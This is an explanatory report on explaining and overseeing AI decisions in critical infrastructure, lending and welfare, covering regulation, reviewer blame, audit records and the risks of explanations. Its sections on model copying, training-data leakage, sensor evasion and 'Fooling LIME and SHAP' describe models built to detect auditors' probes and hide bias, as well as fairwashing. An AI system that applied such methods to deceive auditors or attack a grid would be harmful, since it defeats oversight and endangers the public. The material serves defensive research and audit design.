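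US federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It treats AI as high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, and it presumes that AI is high-impact when used for safety-critical functions of infrastructure such as dams and electrical grids. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who run them, and provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe. People affected should have access to human review and an appeal where appropriate. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system unless it obtains a waiver. The memorandum applies to a dam that the US Army runs, but not to a private utility.

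Private lenders in the United States have an older duty, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Saying that an applicant did not reach the required score is not enough. Unlike the GDPR, this law applies whether a person or a computer made the decision. However, it does not guarantee that a human will review the refusal, so an applicant who learns the reasons may still have nobody to correct a mistake.

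Japan relies mainly on voluntary rules. The government's AI Guidelines for Business, first published in 2024, set out separate expectations for developers, providers and business users. They recommend keeping logs so that others can verify an AI system's decisions, and giving affected people information to a reasonable extent. Japan's 2025 law on promoting AI contains no fines. A Japanese railway can adapt the guidelines to its own equipment more easily than a European utility can adapt the AI Act, but its passengers and employees have less legal protection if it ignores the guidelines.

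### Who takes the blame when review fails

The AI Act imposes its duties on organisations, not on the individual reviewer. After an accident, though, investigators and employers will look for the person who approved the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and the human nearest to an automated system can similarly take the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it.

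One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. When a light on the control panel went out, the operators concluded that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. They reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. The operators made a serious mistake, but they were working with a misleading display, inadequate training and about a hundred alarms going off, none of which they had chosen.

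An AI explanation can put a reviewer in the same position. If it attributes a transformer's high score to dissolved gas when the real cause is a broken sensor, an engineer who accepts it will appear to have had good reasons for doing so and to have ignored nothing. The more information the screen displayed, the easier it is to argue afterwards that the engineer should have known the explanation was wrong.

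It is fair to hold a reviewer responsible only if they had enough time, the relevant information and the authority to decide otherwise. A welfare officer who must approve 400 flagged payments in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is not enough time to open a file. The organisation set that workload, so it should answer for the errors that result. The call workers in Allegheny County were better placed, because they had the original records and a way to close a wrongly flagged case.

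An operator who had an hour to act, saw a clear warning and ignored it is still at fault, and operators who bore no responsibility would have less reason to check the AI's decisions. Sharma and Pursiainen note that autonomous systems make it unclear how responsibility is divided among designers, operators and infrastructure owners. A utility can reduce this problem by writing down before deployment who is responsible for the model's accuracy, the display, staffing and each type of decision.

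Liability law may shift some of the cost to manufacturers. A revised EU directive on defective products treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a faulty system can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. If the technology's complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect when the evidence shows it is likely. The directive does not stop an employer from disciplining the operator.

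### Records that make a review auditable

Memory is a poor source for establishing whether a reviewer had time, information and authority. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but these logs mainly cover what the system did. They might show that an engineer cancelled an alarm at 14:06, but not why or what was on the screen. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a discussion platform hosted by the European Commission, makes this point with a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital would need to show what the clinician saw (including the confidence score), which model version produced the recommendation, and what other information was available.

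An auditor needs more detail than a developer who is repairing the model. A record of one transformer review might contain:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Output and model version | 80% risk of failure, version 3.2 |
| What the screen displayed | Score, gas trend and explanation, but no load history |
| Time available and time spent | Two days, 40 minutes |
| Checks made without the AI | Oil sample, normal |
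| Authority | Engineer could cancel the outage alone |
| Decision and reason | Cancelled, gas sensor faulty |
| Later outcome | No fault found at the next inspection |

The engineer should record the reason for a decision when making it, before anyone knows the outcome. The utility should also keep a copy of the explanation as displayed, because some methods give different scores when run again, and retraining may have changed the model since. It should document approvals as well as overrides, because otherwise an auditor cannot tell a careful approval from an automatic one.

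Records of many decisions can show that an operator is approving them without really reviewing them. Suppose a system is wrong 1% of the time and an operator approves 1,000 of its decisions without a single override. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 decisions were correct is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or less than one in 20,000, so the operator almost certainly approved some wrong ones. The auditor should look at how long each approval took and what the operator could have checked before concluding that the operator was careless.

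The AI Act requires organisations to keep a high-risk system's logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, generally at least six months. Six months may be enough for a switching plan whose effects appear the same day. But a transformer that an engineer wrongly cleared could fail two years later, so the utility should keep the logs for that decision for at least as long as the decision can cause harm.

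Detailed records can also make operators defensive. If every override may count against them, they may find it safer to follow the AI. European aviation law deals with a similar problem through "just culture", which generally protects staff from punishment when they report honest mistakes, but not for gross negligence or deliberate violations. A utility could adopt the same rule for AI review and apply it equally to operators who overrode a correct decision and those who accepted a wrong one.

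## What explanation costs and what can replace it

When a utility explains its AI decisions, by choice or because a law requires it, some of the explanations may reach people who want to misuse them. Explanations also take up reviewers' time and can make a system look safer than it is. A utility has to weigh these drawbacks against the benefits and consider ways of controlling an AI system that don't require explanations.

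### Copying a model

Anyone who can query a model can try to copy it by training a new model on its answers. Explanations can make this quicker. If a model calculates a transformer's risk as 0.5 × years of age + 2 × degrees of overheating, a rival who sees only whether each transformer sets off an alarm must try many readings to work out the two multipliers. A gradient explanation, which reports how much the risk changes with each input, reveals both in one reply.

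Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one, a copy of a network that reads handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, while queries that returned only the answer took 1,000 to do the same. Counterfactuals also help attackers copy a model, because they show where its decision changes. With 1,000 queries, attackers built a copy that agreed with the original on about 93% of cases in a census dataset. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) shows that the best possible counterfactuals also let attackers copy decision trees efficiently.

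Attributions seem to reveal less. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the components of a published attack that used LIME and SHAP to choose its next query. Across six datasets, changing the inputs that the explanation ranked highest worked no better overall than changing random ones. LIME's output also shows the ranges into which it sorts each measurement, and knowing their boundaries raised the copy's agreement with the original by up to 41 percentage points. But by default those boundaries are quartiles of the background data, so an attacker with similar data can calculate them. An attack that did so, without using any explanations, beat the published one by 7.0 points on continuous measurements.

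A vendor that withholds SHAP scores may therefore gain little protection, at least for the simple tabular models in these tests. Gradients and exact counterfactuals are more sensitive. However, a utility that can run the model freely can work out counterfactuals itself, so the access that lets it check the model also lets it copy the model. A vendor can manage this risk with a known customer through a contract and query logs, which is harder with anonymous internet users.

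### Revealing private data

Explanations can also help an attacker work out whether a particular record was in the training data. This matters when being in the data reveals something private, as with a model trained only on patients with one disease. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) showed that gradient explanations can leak this information. Gradients depend partly on how far a record lies from the model's decision boundary, and training tends to move the boundary away from the records it uses.

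The risk varies widely. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues review, an attack on a credit model used the distance from each record to its counterfactual to identify about 5% of the training records, while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. If the attacker started with equal numbers of training and other records, about five in six flagged records would be training records. The same approach did little better than guessing in several tests on other data. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the defences tested in *DeepLeak* (2026) reduced leakage by 46.5–95%, and the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average.

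An explanation can reveal the inputs of the case it explains, even if that case was never in the training data. For a linear formula with independent inputs, an input's SHAP score is its multiplier times its distance from the average. If the multiplier for age is 0.5 and a transformer's age scores 5, the transformer is ten years older than average. The same arithmetic could reveal private data, such as a loan applicant's income, from its score, even if the report leaves the income out. Researchers have reconstructed private inputs from Shapley reports on commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Organisations should therefore protect an explanation as carefully as the record behind it.

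### Gaming a decision

People who know how a model scores them can change their behaviour to get a better score. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports an experiment on this with 1,557 people in Kenya. An app recorded how they used their phones, and some could earn money if it classified them as, for example, high earners. When the researchers revealed the scoring rule, the predictions of standard models became 23% worse on average. The loss was only about 8% for a model that accounted for how easily people could manipulate each behaviour. For instance, it is easier to send more texts than to receive more calls.

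Björkegren and colleagues also cite a case from Colombia, where local officials learned the eligibility rule for a welfare programme. The resulting manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

If a utility pays contractors to lower transformers' risk scores, a contractor could game a score by filtering the oil, which reduces the score from 30% to 6% but leaves the internal fault in place. The utility would do better to pay for the repair than for a lower score. A known rule can be harmless or even useful if the easiest way to improve the score is to improve the thing it measures. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (2020) gives the example of a car insurer whose rule leads drivers to behave in ways that prevent accidents. The rule still predicts accidents, and the insurer pays fewer claims. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) likewise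 identifies conditions under which a firm gains by publishing its algorithm.

Organisations also have selfish reasons to exaggerate the danger. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that organisations can use warnings about gaming and trade secrets to hide bias or inefficiency. They propose starting with error rates by type of error and social group, because these don't reveal how to game or copy the system. If the errors fall mostly on one group, the organisation would have to justify the pattern or disclose more. They also propose giving different information to different audiences. A utility could follow this by giving its engineers full access to the model and publishing only the error rates.

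### Locating weak points in infrastructure

An intruder could learn from a counterfactual which sensor to falsify. In the transformer example, faking a normal temperature reading would be enough to keep a failing unit in service. Security researchers call this evasion. Magara and colleagues cite work showing that attributions can reduce the number of queries an evasion attack needs. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) says in a footnote that explanations may help malicious users discover exploits.

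It is uncertain how much explaining a model's decisions would help someone attack a real grid. An intruder who can already falsify sensor readings may know enough not to need an explanation. A table showing which lines would overload after each failure is probably more useful to a saboteur, and utilities produced such tables long before machine learning. It makes sense to guard explanations in the same way, by restricting and logging access. Hiding them from operators would be a mistake, because an engineer who learns that a single thermometer's reading can suppress an alarm can install a second thermometer.

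### Explanations designed to mislead

Sometimes the organisation that supplies an explanation wants it to mislead. LIME and KernelSHAP explain a decision by testing the model on altered copies of the case, many of which look unlike any real one. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) shows how a dishonest owner can exploit this. The owner trains a detector to tell real cases from altered copies, then uses a biased model to decide the real cases and a harmless one to process the copies. The harmless model's outputs shape the explanation, which hides the bias.

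The researchers built models that decided purely by race or, for German credit data, by sex. They then disguised these models by making the harmless part depend on one or two decoy inputs. The table shows how often the sensitive input lost its place as the most important one:

| Data | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 100% | 84% | 67% |
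| Crime in US communities | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | Not tested |

The models disguised against LIME made exactly the same decisions on real cases as the openly biased models. The models disguised against SHAP made the same decisions as the biased models in only 75–91% of cases, because the detector sometimes misclassified a real case as an altered copy.

*Fairwashing* (2019) describes a simpler trick, in which a company shows an auditor a readable model that imitates its black box but treats groups more equally. Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of 500 men and 40% of 500 women. A readable model that approves 55% of the men and 47% of the women has an approval gap of 8 points instead of 20. It needs to differ from the real model on only 60 of the 1,000 applicants, so the bank can truthfully tell the auditor that the readable model agrees with the real one 94% of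 the time.

In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that fairwashing works on real data. On four datasets, simple models with less than half the unfairness of the black box still agreed with it on more than 81–96% of cases. Honest imitations agreed only slightly more often, so an auditor can't detect fairwashing from agreement alone. The misleading models also worked on people outside the group the researchers had built them for.

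Some defences make the altered copies more realistic, so that they are harder to distinguish from real records. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) describes several of these, and *SHLIME* (2025) combines LIME and SHAP to expose hidden bias. Cohort Shapley should also resist the attack by Slack and colleagues, because it uses only real records, and the biased model does not hide its bias on those. However, a high score for race would not by itself prove bias.

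*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography instead. A bank first publishes a code that commits it to one model without revealing the model. With each decision, it sends the customer a proof that it calculated the LIME explanation correctly from that model. This prevents the bank from explaining one model while using another. In tests, the bank took up to 1.5 minutes to generate each proof and the customer took 0.12 seconds to check it. However, the proof doesn't make LIME faithful, because a bank could commit to a disguised model from the start, run LIME on it correctly and pass the check.

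A model's decisions are harder to disguise than its explanations. Counting predictions by race would have exposed the COMPAS model that Slack and colleagues built, because it gave every African American defendant the same answer. A utility that suspects a vendor's model of scoring transformers by location can compare the scores of real units that have similar readings but are at different substations. Changing a unit's location in the data and rerunning the model is usually quicker, but a dishonest vendor could train the model to detect altered cases.

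### False assurance

Explanations can make managers and regulators trust an AI system too much, even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Afroogh and colleagues describe large companies that ran hiring algorithms without human oversight because explanations made the algorithms seem fair, which led to discrimination. They also describe physicians who relied too much on sepsis predictions that came with explanations, although the model had learned hospital workflows and not the disease. The paper covers each case in a sentence, so it is hard to judge how much the explanations contributed. It also cites an experiment in which people trusted empty placebo explanations about as much as real ones.

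A manager who sees an explanation on every screen may assume that operators are checking the decisions, and may then remove a second reviewer or cut the testing budget. In that case, the explanation has made the system less safe, even if it is accurate. Regulators could reduce this risk by asking how many planted errors the reviewers catch, which a demonstration of the explanation screen does not measure.

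### What a review is worth

A simple calculation shows when explanations justify the time they take. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of errors that reviewers catch, and *L* the loss from each error. Reviewers also wrongly overturn a share *w* of correct decisions, at a cost of *k* each, and spend time worth *t* on every decision. The value of review per decision is

*V* = *e* × *c* × *L* − (1 − *e*) × *w* × *k* − *t*

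Suppose 5% of decisions are wrong, each error costs 100, and reviewers catch 30% of the errors. They also overturn 2% of correct decisions at a cost of 10 each, and their time costs 1 per decision. The net benefit of review is then 1.5 − 0.19 − 1 = 0.31 per decision.

If explanations raise the time cost to 1.8 and reviewers still catch 30% of errors, the value falls to −0.49, and the utility would do better with no review. At that time cost, reviewers must catch about 40% of errors for review with explanations to break even, and 46% for it to match review without them.

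The required improvement is the extra time cost divided by *e* × *L*, here 0.8 / 5, or 16 percentage points. The factory workers in Senoner and colleagues' study improved by about 10 points with heatmaps, but they needed no extra time. If each error cost 1,000, an improvement of 1.6 points would be enough. If errors cost 100 but occurred in only 0.5% of decisions, even catching every error would save only 0.5 per decision, less than the extra time cost. An explanation that makes checking faster is easier to justify. If it cut the time cost to 0.6, review would be worth 0.71 even if reviewers caught no more errors than before.

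The calculation leaves out what developers can learn from reviewers' corrections. If those corrections helped reduce the error rate from 5% to 4%, the loss from uncaught errors would fall from 3.5 to 2.8 per decision, a saving of more than twice the value of the original review. The calculation also leaves out legitimacy. A refused loan applicant may be owed reasons even if providing them doesn't save the bank money, and people may accept a decision more readily if somebody can explain it. An average loss of 100 is also a poor summary if most errors do almost no harm and one in a million causes a blackout.

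### Other ways to control an AI system

*The Black Box Problem* (2025), a report on AI in critical infrastructure, concludes that current explanation methods are not robust or stable enough to guarantee safety. It gives the example of a nuclear reactor operator who receives an AI recommendation and has no time to recheck the sensors behind it. The report recommends rigorous verification, safety standards for each sector and strict limits on autonomous opaque systems in the most dangerous roles. The main alternatives to explanation cover different risks:

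| Method | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | How often the system fails in conditions like those of the test | Rare or new conditions |
| Formal verification | That the system obeys a stated rule for every input in a stated range | Faulty sensors, or a badly chosen rule |
| Physical safety limits | That equipment blocks certain dangerous actions, whatever the AI orders | Harmful decisions within the limits |
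| Uncertainty alerts | Which outputs most need review | Confident mistakes |
| Staged deployment | How the system performs in real use while little depends on it | Events that don't happen during the trial |

Formal verification replaces a sample of tests with a mathematical proof. Suppose one part of a network calculates 2 × temperature − load + 1 and changes any negative result to zero. If the scaled temperature is always between 0 and 1 and the scaled load between 0 and 2, the result must be between 0 and 3. Software can calculate such ranges for every part of the network. If the range of the final output is below a limit, no permitted reading can make the output exceed that limit. But in a large network, the calculated ranges can become so wide that the proof fails even when the network is safe.

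Physical safety limits don't depend on understanding the AI. A protective relay disconnects an overloaded line whether the order that overloaded it came from a person or a neural network. But it won't stop an AI system from taking a healthy transformer out of service if that breaks no limit. Engineers also have to foresee a hazard before they can set a limit for it.

Uncertainty alerts can make review much more efficient. Suppose the 20% of decisions about which the system is least certain contain 60% of its errors, which makes their error rate 15%. With the other figures unchanged, reviewing only these decisions is worth 3.33 per reviewed decision, or 0.67 averaged over all decisions, more than double the value of reviewing everything. The extra time that explanations take is also easier to justify, because reviewers need to catch 35% of the errors instead of 46%. But the remaining 40% of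 errors go through unreviewed, and they may include the worst ones, since a model may be completely confident even when its input comes from a broken thermometer.

In a staged deployment, a utility first runs the new system beside the old one without acting on the new system's output. It then uses the system for advice, and later lets it act alone where mistakes do little harm. Swissgrid's Optimizer went from advice to automatic control in this way. The utility should decide in advance what results would justify each step, and what would make it return to an earlier one. It should also choose the trial period carefully, because a trial during three quiet months in spring gives little evidence of how the system will perform at a winter peak.

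These methods can be combined, and most of them work on a black box. They are less useful for finding why a system failed. When a test shows that a model misses faults in old transformers, developers still need to find the cause, and an attribution may help.

### The argument for verification over explanation

Afroogh and nearly 50 co-authors from universities and technology companies argue that the field should stop trying to explain black-box models to users and have experts verify the models' performance instead. They object to post-hoc explanation of complex models, but they support interpretable models and accept that explanation tools help developers with debugging.

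Part of their case is a dilemma. If a second model explains the black box completely and faithfully, the black box wasn't opaque and didn't need a separate explanation. If the second model is incomplete, it needs its own explanation, and so on without end. The dilemma is too strict, because an incomplete explanation can still be true and useful. For example, the statement "With a normal temperature, this transformer would have scored 10%" is exactly true of the model, and an engineer can act on it without knowing anything else about how the model works.

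They also argue that explanations often fail to help people and sometimes harm them. They cite Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, in which a biased AI with explanations made clinicians less accurate. But the clinicians were even less accurate when the biased AI gave no explanations, so the experiment supports the claim that explanations did not solve the problem, but not that they made it worse.

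Like London, Afroogh and colleagues take medicine as their model, since patients rely on tested drugs and trusted doctors without knowing how the drugs work. For AI, experts would design tests for each field, sit on review panels, certify systems and audit predictions. Everyone else would rely on outputs experts had verified. Afroogh and colleagues admit that this could create bottlenecks, bring in experts' biases and give professional gatekeepers too much power.

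They argue that having experts check the explanations too wouldn't help, because an expert who approves an unfaithful explanation only produces "expert-endorsed misinformation". This is a good reason not to let experts judge an explanation by how sensible it sounds, but it doesn't apply to explanations that an expert can test by running the model.

The proposal is weakest where it treats certifying a system and checking a single output as much the same task. Suppose a certified tool was right in 99.9% of its tests, and it now recommends a switching plan that leaves a hospital with only one supply line. The plan passes the power-flow calculation and is the cheapest available, but the operator knows that the hospital's backup generator is out for repair. She can't learn from the test results whether the tool had this information, or whether it prioritized cost over a secure supply, because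 tests reveal a missing fact or a wrong goal only if someone thought to test for it.

The operator needs a fairly modest explanation here: a list of the information the tool used, how old that information was, and the goals and limits the tool applied. Software can copy all of this from the tool's own records, without using a second model to infer it. The list would not show which inputs mattered most, but it would show that the tool had no data on the generator. Someone who knows about the repair still has to read the list.
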